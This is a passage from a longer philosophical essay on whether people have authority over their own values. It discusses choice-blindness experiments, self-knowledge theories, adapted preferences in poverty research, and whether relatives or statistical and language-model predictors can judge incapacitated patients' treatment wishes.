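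One could fairly object that a student who likes the experts' worst jam hasn't made a mistake, but a later experiment by Wilson and others partly addresses this. Students chose a poster to take home, and a few weeks later those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice than those who hadn't. This supports Ebels-Duggan's point that a person who answers haltingly may still care, and it also suggests that a fluent answer can be misleading.

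### Questionnaire values and chosen actions

Researchers can also test what people say about their values by checking whether they act accordingly. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, mainly studied language models, but they also recruited 55 Americans and analysed the answers of the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants first filled in a standard questionnaire in which they compared themselves with 40 short portraits of people. Their answers gave a score for each of ten values, including security, tradition and benevolence.

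They then read more than 100 dilemmas from Reddit and chose one of four actions in each. Language models had written the actions so that each expressed a different value. The correlation between the questionnaire scores and how often people chose the actions expressing each value was 0.41.

Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap", but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation of 0.41 appears to come from the group's average scores on the two measures, which gives only ten pairs of numbers. With so few, it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8. We also can't tell from group averages whether the participants who rated tradition highest most often chose traditional actions. The choices were a rough measure too, since participants who saw the same dilemma twice, with the options in a different order, made the same choice only 69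 per cent of the time.

A further problem arises in a dilemma where a mother is upset that her former partner is taking their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to revisit their agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind her former partner of the family traditions they agreed to uphold. Someone who cares a great deal about tradition might still propose a meeting because they think reminding him of the traditions would start a row.

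Even a well-measured gap wouldn't show that people were wrong about their values. Watson's smoker, for example, knows that she is acting against her concern for her health. These participants also only chose what they would do, so the study reveals less about behaviour than records of actual purchases would.

### Reading one's own mind

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers draws on research on confabulation to argue that we learn about our own attitudes with the same mental faculty we use to understand other people. On his view, this faculty has access only to things like our visible behaviour, our feelings and mental images, and the words we say aloud or silently. It has no direct access to our judgements, decisions or values. When Maja thinks "they shouldn't read my e-mail", she has to interpret those words to know her opinion, as she would if her sister said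 them. She has much more evidence about herself than about her sister, and she interprets it so quickly that she seems to know her opinion directly.

If Carruthers is right, misleading evidence should give people false beliefs about their own attitudes, and these should feel no different from true ones. The altered survey supplies such evidence, and many people accept it. His theory also explains why people's opinions moved when they had only confirmed an altered answer and given no reasons for it. They saw a mark that seemed to be theirs and inferred that they held the opinion it indicated.

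It is less clear what would count against Carruthers's theory. If Maja spots the reversal because she remembers thinking the opposite, or because the statement makes her uneasy, he can say that the memory and the unease are evidence too. A similar problem arises with tests of attitudes that people may not know they have. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn) describes earlier research in which people could predict the pattern of their own results. This seems to favour direct self-knowledge, but people might have based their predictions on small feelings of warmth or discomfort that they noticed. Because the theory can explain why people succeed as well as fail at recognising their own attitudes, the experiments support it less than they first appear to.

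### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran thinks such theories leave out what is special about speaking for oneself. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider whether a war is likely rather than examining my own mind. In the same way, if Maja were asked whether she opposes surveillance, she would normally think about surveillance. If she concludes that it is wrong, she knows what she thinks because she has made up her mind.

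Moran contrasts this with learning about an attitude from evidence. A therapist may persuade a woman that she feels betrayed by her brother, because this would explain much of her behaviour. But when she thinks about her brother, she can't see that he has done anything wrong. She can report the feeling, as she could report someone else's, but she can't express it as her own view of him. Moran regards this as a kind of estrangement, even if the therapist is right.

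He also discusses a gambler from Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* who has resolved to stop. Near the gaming table, the man begins to wonder whether his resolution will hold. His past record is good evidence of whether it will. But if he treats his resolution only as something to predict, he is no longer resolving to stop.

Moran can describe Maja's mistake differently from Carruthers. On his account, when the experimenter asks her why surveillance should be permitted, she thinks about terrorism, finds the case persuasive and makes up her mind. She is then right about what she thinks now and wrong only about what she thought ten minutes ago. The later ratings give this some support, because many people still held the altered opinion when they rated the statement again on a fresh form.

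But this is hardly good deliberation. Maja believed she was already in favour, so she looked for reasons in favour, and if the slip had stayed in place she would probably have found reasons against. Moran's account is about what people normally do when they speak for themselves, so a trick doesn't refute it. The trick does suggest that people can seem to be making up their minds when they are defending a conclusion somebody else gave them.

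The jam experiment raises a different difficulty, because students who thought about their reasons became worse judges of what they were tasting. Moran could reply that he never claimed people know their tastes by deliberating, since liking a jam isn't a conclusion from reasons. That is fair, but some commitments are more like a taste for jam than an opinion about surveillance. A father is unlikely to find out how much he loves his children by asking himself whether they deserve his love.

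Evidence about oneself is also useful. The gambler would be wise to keep his resolution and also leave his wallet at home. But a wife who asked her husband whether he valued their marriage would be upset if he looked through his diary and said that he probably did. His evidence might be excellent, but she was asking for a commitment. Carruthers can accept that people commit themselves by speaking and then try to live up to what they said. He would deny only that this gives them direct knowledge of their attitudes.

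### What follows for authority

The experiments support the claim that self-reports are unreliable, but only on some topics. People are often wrong about what influenced a choice, and many can't tell which side they took a few minutes earlier on a difficult public issue. They are much better at recognising false reports of their own misconduct. In the tablet experiments, unaltered answers hardly changed on average, and more than four in five were on the same side a week later.

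Observers can make the same mistakes, so these findings don't show that they do better. Hall and colleagues knew Maja's original opinion only because she had told them. The raters had only her explanation, and would have concluded from it that she favoured surveillance. Nisbett and Wilson likewise reported that observers who merely read about an experiment gave much the same explanations as the participants. They took this as evidence that participants had no inside knowledge, but it also means that the observers were wrong in the same way.

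Observers sometimes judge a person more accurately than the person does. Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, found that friends were better judges of people's intelligence and creativity, while people were better judges of their own anxiety. Values resemble both kinds of trait, since they show partly in conduct and may stay partly private. Showing that observers know a person's values better would therefore require testing values in particular, which the clipboard experiment didn't do.

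Whether people lack authority over their values depends on what authority means. It is partly a presumption that people are right about what they value, which a good reason for doubt can overturn. Choice blindness is such a reason when someone else has recorded a person's answer and read it back to her. The presumption is safer when she has stated the same view several times, unprompted and to different people. On Carruthers's account, her authority depends on how good her evidence is, so someone with better evidence could in principle have it instead.

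For Moran, authority also comes from being the person who has to make up her mind, which nobody else can do for her, however much they know. The debriefing supports his point. Once Maja has seen the slip and both versions of the statement, a psychologist may be able to predict which she will choose, but she still has to decide which one she is prepared to defend, or admit that she is torn. A town council that wanted to act on her answers would do better to show her both versions again a week later than to ask the psychologist what she really thinks.

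## A list of what every life needs: deprivation and adapted preferences

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed the health of villagers in Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the findings in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Widows in India were generally more deprived than widowers, yet Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) reports that only 2.5 per cent of the widows surveyed said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. For indifferent health alone, the figures were zero for widows and 45.6 per cent for widowers.

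Subtracting the second pair of figures from the first leaves 2.9 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows who called themselves ill. The two groups therefore differed almost entirely in how many complained of indifferent health. Some of this difference may have been real, because the widowers may have been older. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports that Indian husbands are about six years older than their wives, so a woman can be widowed fairly young. But age hardly explains why no widow thought her health was indifferent a year after a famine.

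Sen found a similar pattern across Indian states in a 2002 article, *Health: perception versus observation*. People in Kerala live longest and report the most illness. In Bihar, where lives are shorter and schools and clinics are poor, people report very little illness. Someone who has never seen a doctor may not know that her tiredness is a treatable condition.

A second interview a week later might have helped Maja sort out her views on surveillance. It probably would not have helped here, because the widows' answers may have been stable.

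### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named this sort of problem after Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he describes people who stop wanting what they can't have, without realising that this is why they stopped. He distinguishes them from Stoics, who deliberately train themselves to want less, and from people who have tried two ways of life and learned which they like. He also suggests a partial test. If a woman could easily move to the city and still wants to stay in her village, necessity can't have shaped her wish.

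Preferences that people form by adjusting to poor or unjust conditions are now usually called adaptive or adapted preferences. Elster's own idea was narrower, since it describes only a process and doesn't refer to any objective standard of well-being (LibreTexts, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Sen was more interested in the result. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argues that it makes sense for people without hope of change to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this saves them from constant disappointment. A researcher who measured how far their desires were satisfied would conclude that they were doing well, but Sen holds that an underfed person is deprived whatever the measure shows.

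He also discusses the common observation that a woman in rural India, asked about her own welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family is doing. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such a society. Sen thinks this is a serious mistake. He argues that "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived", since a woman who doesn't distinguish her interests from her family's is unlikely to object when she gets less food or medicine than the men.

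Sen answers this partly by separating a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has. A grandmother who gives her dinner to the children may know exactly what she values, and may be right to value it, but she is still hungry. So an outsider can correct what someone says about her condition without correcting what she says about her values.

Deprivation can affect people's values. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for more than forty years. Only men at the kiln could move up to better-paid work. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma didn't think any of this was wrong. She accepted it as the way things were and didn't waste energy being upset.

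Jayamma is a difficult case for both main positions on how to learn what people value. An observer would see her go to work every day and never ask for promotion, and an interviewer would hear no complaint. Taylor's account of meaning suggests why asking her to articulate her values might not be enough. If a situation gets its meaning by contrast with others, someone who has never come across a kiln that promotes women may not think to call hers unfair. She could also know it is unfair and see no point in discussing it with a visiting philosopher.

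### Ten capabilities

Nussbaum thinks we can't use Elster's account of how preferences adapt to decide which preferences to distrust. Most children who dream of being opera singers eventually give up the dream because their voices aren't good enough, and nobody thinks this is a problem. To say that Jayamma's adjustment was bad and theirs was fine, we need a view about what people ought to be able to have.

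Her view takes the form of a list. It builds on Sen's idea of a capability, which is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community. Actually doing or being it is a functioning. Anna's father, who keeps a fast with food in the house, has the capability to be well nourished even on days when he goes hungry, and a man who is starving in a famine does not. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee every citizen at least a minimum level of ten capabilities:

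1. Life: not dying prematurely.
2. Bodily health: including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: including education and freedom of religious and artistic expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and planning one's life by it.
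7. Affiliation: living with and for others, and being treated as someone of equal worth.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and working on equal terms with others.

The minimums are separate, so a government can't make up for a lack of free speech by providing more food. Nussbaum deliberately keeps the list vague so that each country can fill in the details. The sixth item is that people should be able to work out their own values, which softens the contrast between specifying values from outside and letting people articulate them.

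She justifies the list by appealing to the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, which she draws from Aristotle and Marx. For each capability, she asks readers to consider whether a life entirely without it would be worthy of a human being, and to test their answer against their other convictions. She also borrows John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus". A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist might all accept the list as a basis for politics, each for their own reasons, without agreeing about God or the point of life.

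Agreement therefore matters to Nussbaum, but it isn't what makes an item belong on the list. If it were, Jayamma's contentment would count against equal pay. Nussbaum thinks people's desires matter because a list that nobody wanted would be politically unstable, and because what people want under good conditions is some evidence that the list is right. By good conditions she means, roughly, that people have information, are secure against desperate need and aren't afraid of those above them. She adds that people who gain these capabilities seldom want to give them up.

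In one of Nussbaum's examples, women in a desert area near Mahabubnagar in southern India were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy or feel angry about them until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand clean water. The women may have discovered what they had reason to want. A sceptic could say that the organisers gave them the opinion, much as Hall and colleagues used a clipboard to give people opinions. But dirty water makes people ill whether or not they mind it, which strongly favours Nussbaum in this case. The sceptic would be harder to answer if the women had begun to demand something less obviously good for them.

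### Who writes the list

The philosopher Alison Jaggar raised this problem in a 2006 article, *Reasoning about Well-Being*. Nussbaum says that informed desires support her list and corrupt ones don't count against it, but she also decides which desires are informed. Jayamma's agreement with an item is therefore evidence for it, while her disagreement may be taken as a sign of adaptation. Jaggar thinks a philosopher with much more power than the people she writes about should question her own judgement as closely as theirs.

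Nussbaum can reply that she states her conditions for trusting a desire without mentioning the list. Other people can check whether a woman can read, or would be beaten for giving the wrong answer. Nussbaum also presents the list as open to revision, and says that conversations with women in India led her to give more weight to bodily integrity and property. This answers part of the objection, but she still chose whom to talk to and what to change. Clark (2005), in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-Being*, finds that the list owes much more to Aristotle and other ancient Greeks than to studies of what people value, despite her claim that it reflects years of cross-cultural discussion.

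Sen has never published a complete list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he accepts the use of lists but objects to a "fixed and final" one that theorists draw up in advance, for every purpose, without public discussion. A list for measuring extreme poverty should differ from one for judging human rights. Circumstances also change. Sen says it was reasonable in India in 1947 to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country and beyond. The internet has since made that capability very important. Public discussion may also help people understand better what matters, and a list fixed beforehand would deny them that chance.

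Nussbaum answers that a theory of justice has to specify which freedoms matter. Some freedoms are trivial and others, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute, are harmful, so it isn't enough to favour freedom in general and leave the rest to discussion. Constitutions protect certain rights so that a majority can't decide to abandon them.

Clark notes that Sen relies on a partial list anyway. To show that income and happiness are poor measures of well-being, Sen has to give examples of what they miss, such as being well nourished or able to appear in public without shame, and he treats these as obviously valuable. Public discussion also depends on some of the same capabilities. A widow who can't read, or whose brother-in-law decides whether she eats, won't contribute much at a village meeting. If the other villagers expect as little for her as she does, they could discuss her welfare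 without mentioning her health.

So Sen needs a few fixed points to start a fair discussion, and Nussbaum needs discussion to test her list. They are closer than they first appear, since she allows revisions and he allows provisional lists. But they still differ over what should happen when a fair discussion rejects an item. Sen would consider that a good reason to drop it, at least for the purpose at hand, while Nussbaum would want to re-examine the discussion.

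### Bargaining with bad options

If a young woman in a strict household says she prefers to stay indoors and to veil when she goes out, an outsider with a list of what every life needs might conclude that she has adapted to oppression. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to this reasoning in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), which discusses women who live in seclusion in a Sufi community in Old Delhi. She says Western writers tend to picture such women either as prisoners, who obey only because someone forces them, or as dupes, who have accepted the values of the men around them without question.

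The women she describes are neither. They dislike some things about veiling, including the restrictions on their movements and schooling. They also value it as part of their religion and their family's standing, and they know that a woman who gave it up could lose the support of the people she depends on. Narayan describes their choice with the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti's phrase "bargaining with patriarchy". The women can't have the good parts of veiling without the bad, and they accept both after weighing them.

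A shopper's receipt shows only which of the baskets she could afford she liked best. Similarly, if a woman accepts seclusion in return for a home, an outsider learns only that she prefers having both to destitution. To find out what she thinks of seclusion itself, the outsider could ask her, or help arrange for her to keep the home without it and see what she chooses.

Serene Khader accepts much of this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), but keeps the idea of an adapted preference. On her definition, a person's preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we would expect her to change it under better conditions. Having such a preference doesn't imply that she is irrational or can't think for herself. A woman may eat too little because she believes that women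 need less food, yet have excellent judgement about money and know that her husband is lazy.

Khader also warns development workers against mistaking a trade-off for a distorted preference. A mother who gives the best food to her son may think he matters more than her daughter. Or she may expect him to support her in old age, because she lives where daughters move away and widows have no pension. In that case she needs a pension, and a course on self-esteem would insult her. Khader thinks a worker who suspects that a preference is adapted should take this as a reason to talk with the people concerned, who should help decide whether anything is wrong and what to do about it.

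This seems the most defensible use of the idea. Its weak point is the prediction of what a person would want under better conditions. Nobody has seen her in those conditions, and an outsider will be tempted to assume she would want what he wants.

Evidence from women who start earning money gives that prediction a little support. Sen argues that members of a household both cooperate and bargain, and that a woman will tend to come away with less if she attaches less value to her own well-being or if her family thinks she contributes little. He cites Maria Mies's study of women in Narsapur who made lace at home for the world market. They saw lace-making as a spare-time activity rather than real work, so they couldn't bargain for a fair wage. In Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad, by contrast, most said their families treated them better because of their earnings,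 and many thought women should have their own income.

Sen's explanation is that recognised paid work gives a woman more to fall back on and may also give her a clearer sense of her own interests. The causation could partly run the other way, since a woman with some say at home finds it easier to take a job. But if Sen is even partly right, an outsider who wants to know what such women value might learn more by helping them find paid work than by improving a questionnaire.

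### What poor people say

Researchers can also compare philosophers' lists with what poor people say about a good life. The largest attempt to ask them is *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank project led by Deepa Narayan. For one of its volumes, *Crying Out for Change* (2000), researchers held discussions with about 20,000 poor people in 23 countries. They sorted the answers under five headings: having enough, being physically well, getting on with others, security, and freedom of choice and action. People also talked about peace of mind, and about being able to bring up their children and see them married and settled.

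Most of this would fit somewhere on Nussbaum's list, though concern for other species, which is a separate item on the list, wasn't among the five headings. But broad headings make agreement easy to find. "Getting on with others" could cover a woman who wants friends and one who wants her daughters-in-law to obey her, and it was the researchers who put both under the same heading.

In 1998, David Clark's interviewers questioned 157 people in two South African communities, an urban township near Cape Town and a small rural town. They asked open questions first, such as what the most important aspects of a good life were, and then asked about particular items, so that they could look for agreement without having suggested the answers. Clark (2003), in *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being*, reports that most people seemed to share a vision of development that didn't fundamentally conflict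 with most of the capabilities Nussbaum and Sen advocate.

Clark's 2005 paper, which draws on the same fieldwork, concentrates on what the philosophers leave out. People wanted good clothes to look smart at church or to attract the opposite sex. They watched television to take their minds off their worries, and played sport for the love of winning. Many valued Coca-Cola because it tasted good and was clean and safe to drink. Some drank beer to forget their problems. Pleasure and status came up often. Yet Sen says little about pleasure in discussing well-being, and Nussbaum, who once listed it separately, later made it part of another item.

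An outsider might dismiss some of these answers as adapted preferences or the result of advertising. Clark admits that he can't tell whether the people who valued Coca-Cola knew it was bad for their teeth, because the interviewers asked only for reasons. Someone who drinks to forget his problems might also prefer a life without those problems. But plenty of rich people care about fashion and football too, and a philosopher who leaves them off a list because they seem unworthy is reporting his own tastes.

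*Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation* (Clark and Qizilbash, 2007) describes a larger survey from 2001, which interviewed 941 adults in three places, including an isolated village on the Namibian border. An earlier national survey had asked what the government could do to help, which tends to produce a wish list, because people don't ask for water if they already have a tap. The 2001 survey instead asked only for the bare essentials anyone needs to cope, whether or not the respondent had them. It also asked how much of each a person needs to get by, and how much to live well. Clark and Qizilbash suggest treating a need as part of the core of poverty if hardly anyone disputes it, which would let the people surveyed decide what goes on the list.

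This method would fail if most respondents had lowered their standards. In the version published a year later, Clark and Qizilbash (2008) say that a first look at the data gave no conclusive evidence of this. *Core Poverty, Basic Capabilities and Vagueness*, an earlier paper on South Africa, had reported some evidence that people had adapted to their living conditions. The surveys were designed to detect adaptation partly by looking for inconsistencies between people's answers to open questions and their answers about listed items, but someone who had thoroughly adapted might answer consistently. South Africa may also be an easy case. Clark thinks the struggle against apartheid left most people there with clear views about what they have reason to value, whereas the widows of Singur had no such movement.

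Clark (2007) reviews the wider evidence in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being* and concludes that adaptation to poverty isn't universal, and that where it occurs it may be much less damaging than philosophers suppose. Many people who put up with bad conditions can evidently still say what would be better. It would therefore be a mistake to discount what poor people say just because they are poor. Clark sensibly suggests accepting their answers unless there is a clear reason to think they are distorted.

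### What an outsider may add

Critics on the political right think even this leaves too much room for interference. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argues that talk of adaptive preferences points towards dangerous paternalism because it lets other people overrule choices they disapprove of. The danger is real, and plenty of colonial officials believed they knew what colonized people would want if they were enlightened. But the objection applies more to what outsiders do with the idea than to the idea itself. Someone can believe that Jayamma has come to expect too little and conclude only that the kiln should let women apply for the better jobs.

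Nussbaum's emphasis on capabilities helps because an opportunity leaves the decision with the person who has it. If the kiln opens its better jobs to women and Jayamma prefers to keep carrying bricks, nobody has forced her to change. She may instead find that she wants one of those jobs, which would be better evidence of her values than her earlier silence or the philosopher's list. But opportunities can also do harm. If most women in a community give up seclusion, those who keep it may find that it no longer brings the respect it used to.

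How much an outsider may add also depends on what he is claiming. If a doctor had tested the blood of the Singur widows and found half of them anaemic, the results would have been good evidence against their answers. A widow who disagreed would have been mistaken, and the doctor could properly have told her so and offered her iron tablets. He might also have told her not to give her food to her grandchildren, but the blood test would not have shown that she was wrong to do so, and she might have had much to say in reply.

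## Patients who cannot speak: relatives and statistical predictors

A widow in Singur could have told the doctor why she gave her dinner to her grandchildren, but some patients cannot communicate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a married woman of 26, called S. Her heart stopped at home one morning, and lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

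In many countries, the person who decides for a patient, called a surrogate, is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, published in September 2026, divides this rule into a factual question about what the patient would decide if she were in this situation and able to decide, and a moral claim that people should act on that decision. Surrogates can also go by the patient's best interests, meaning whatever would be best for her overall.

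The factual question is odd, because a woman who could decide wouldn't be in S's condition. When Karen Quinlan's father asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to let doctors switch off her respirator, the court's 1976 ruling imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware that she would soon return to her condition. An advance directive, in which people write down beforehand how they want to be treated, can make such imagining unnecessary. But most people never write one, and those who do often fail to foresee what happens to them.

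### How well relatives guess

Researchers use imaginary cases to test how well relatives can predict a patient's wishes. In one case, the patient has been in a coma and on a breathing machine for a few months after a stroke, and is unlikely to wake. The patient says whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped, and a relative separately guesses her answer.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

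The finding about discussion is less certain than the 68 per cent figure. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, lists two small studies that suggest the opposite. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had talked about the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Perhaps the effect depends on the conversation. A couple can agree that neither wants to end up "a vegetable" without finding out whether they mean the same thing by it.

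Partners don't seem to know each other's broader wishes any better. In *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of 667 Swiss people over fifty, partners correctly answered an average of about 1.9 of 3 questions on treatments and about 5.1 of 11 on other end-of-life preferences.

Earp and colleagues write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance", which understates their accuracy if chance means a coin toss. But a coin toss is also too low a standard. In one American survey of 1,311 adults, 75 per cent said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who answered "no" for all of them would have been right three times in four.

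Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule of this sort. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance that she would be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule, which took no account of who the patient was, was right in 78.5 per cent of cases. Surrogates, who had known the patients for years, were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier.

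However, two methods with equal scores can lead to different people getting the wrong treatment. Suppose 75 out of 100 people would refuse treatment in a given scenario. The rule is right about those 75 and wrong about the other 25. Relatives could also be right about 75 people, but these might be 60 of the majority and 15 of the minority. If the aim is to follow each person's own values, it matters that the rule fails everyone whose values are unusual.

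### When the patient changes her mind

A patient's earlier answers aren't a perfect guide either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable but roughly 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If S had filled in a form at 22, it might not have predicted her answer at 26 much better than her husband could.

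This also suggests a limit on how accurately anyone could predict a patient's choices. If people waver when they answer questions about imaginary comas, even someone who understood S perfectly would not predict every box she ticked. Earp and colleagues accept that surrogates may already be close to that limit, though nobody has shown that they are.

*Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a 2024 review, points out that serious illness can radically change what people want, and that once a patient loses capacity there is nothing to compare a prediction with. The published accuracy figures therefore measure how well predictions match what people say about an illness most of them haven't had.

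### Predicting from other people, and from her own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about imaginary medical situations and record characteristics such as each person's age, sex, education and religion. When a patient like S lost capacity, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the program would use the answers of people like her to estimate what she would have wanted.

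Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would further train a language model on material by or about one person, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. She could also play games that made her trade one outcome against another. The resulting "digital psychological twin" would predict which treatment she would want, how much say she would give her family, and how sure she was about each.

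*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first program that learned such predictions from data. Georg Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from the kind of information in medical records, and one that added people's personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

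It isn't clear that the personal information contributed much. The hosts of the medical podcast Code & Cure recalled, in *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, that partners were right about 58 per cent of the time, and that facts such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their stated values did. They also recalled that many partners said they didn't know. Admitting this at a bedside is much less dangerous than guessing wrong, so a single accuracy score may be unfair to partners.

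Others have tested language models. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) that GPT-4 predicted about 70 per cent of choices between two treatments. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent after 5 sample choices to 64 per cent after 10, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes what appears to be the same work. The 50 "patients" were synthetic, based on real people's choices in a study of cancer care, and each made 48 choices between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that the figure of about 70 per cent came from data in which patients had similar preferences. A model can do well on such data by learning what the average patient wants, which doesn't help it predict what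 an unusual patient would choose. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might do better.

Nobody has yet tested the personalised predictor that Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues have in mind. They were still working on a prototype in April 2026, according to their paper *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They hope for about 85 per cent accuracy, because language models reached that figure in a study that gave them two-hour interviews with the people whose answers they predicted. But the 85 per cent was relative to how consistently those people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the models' raw accuracy was lower.

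### Right for the wrong reasons

Suppose a predictor correctly indicates that S would refuse the feeding tube. The prediction may be based on her age, sex and type of health insurance, but people don't refuse feeding tubes because they belong to a demographic group. S might have refused because she dreaded being a burden, or because she thought a life without other people wasn't worth having.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares this to convicting someone on statistics alone. If 90 of the 100 people in a stadium climbed in without paying, most of us would still object to fining one of them on that evidence, even though that person probably didn't pay. Earp and colleagues attribute the strongest version of the objection to Stephen John, who holds that a decision for a patient should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence that she took into account, or would have. Marchegiani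 (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, similarly holds that the patient's own values should guide the decision.

Earp and colleagues answer that we don't hold relatives to this standard. If S had told her husband last month that she would never want a feeding tube, he could pass this on without knowing why, and nobody would accuse him of disrespecting her. They add that many patients can't explain their preferences even when doctors ask.

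The reply does not account for an advantage the husband has in this example. He is repeating what S said, and her statement has authority because she made it about her own treatment. A prediction from her shopping history lacks that authority, even though the history is hers. So the reply works well for a predictor trained on what S said about medical care, and much less well for one trained on her other online data.

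They also suggest that a predictor could give reasons. In an example they quote, it cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke. This would be useful because John's family could find the email and judge whether he meant it. But the citation wouldn't show that the email had produced the prediction, since language models can supply a plausible reason after the fact, as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment did.

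Another option, proposed by Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, is to use predictors to help judge a patient's best interests. On that approach, if most people like S would hate a treatment, that is ordinary evidence that it might be bad for her, and nobody has to pretend that she made the decision.

### Did she mean it?

John's email raises a second objection. He wrote it while upset about a particular man, and he may have thought differently a month later. Social media posts are even less reliable, because people write them partly to impress others. Several critics whom Earp and colleagues answer say that such text reflects how someone wanted to appear, or what she was afraid to say.

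Earp and colleagues reply that patients could exclude any source they wished, and that people also perform for others in formal interviews about their care. If a man's children are present when he is asked about dying, he may well say that family is all that matters to him. This is true, but an interviewer can ask him again in private. Nobody can ask S whether she stands by an old post, and a model trained on a thousand of her posts could mistake a mood for a conviction in any of them.

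It is also not entirely clear what a predictor should predict. Suppose a patient would have refused an injection because he was terrified of needles, although he very much wanted to live. Earp and colleagues say that a predictor should go by his deeper values and recommend the injection. Most people would agree, but somebody then has to decide which of the patient's likely choices express his values and which are lapses. That requires a normative assumption, as Ruth's robot did. If Earp and colleagues are right, the accuracy tests also measure the wrong thing. They check whether a program predicts the box a person ticks, so a program that correctly ignored someone's fear of needles would score lower.

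### Who should decide

Better predictions wouldn't by themselves show that a program should replace S's husband. She might have wanted him to decide even if he was likely to get it wrong, because she trusted him or thought it was his place. Or she might have wanted to spare him the decision. Many surrogates find these decisions very distressing, and some patients care more about protecting their families than about getting a particular treatment.

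Patients' views on family involvement seem to depend on what they know. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave it priority after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. By contrast, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that a common theme in interviews with 26 experienced surrogates was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Twenty-one of them still liked the idea of a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

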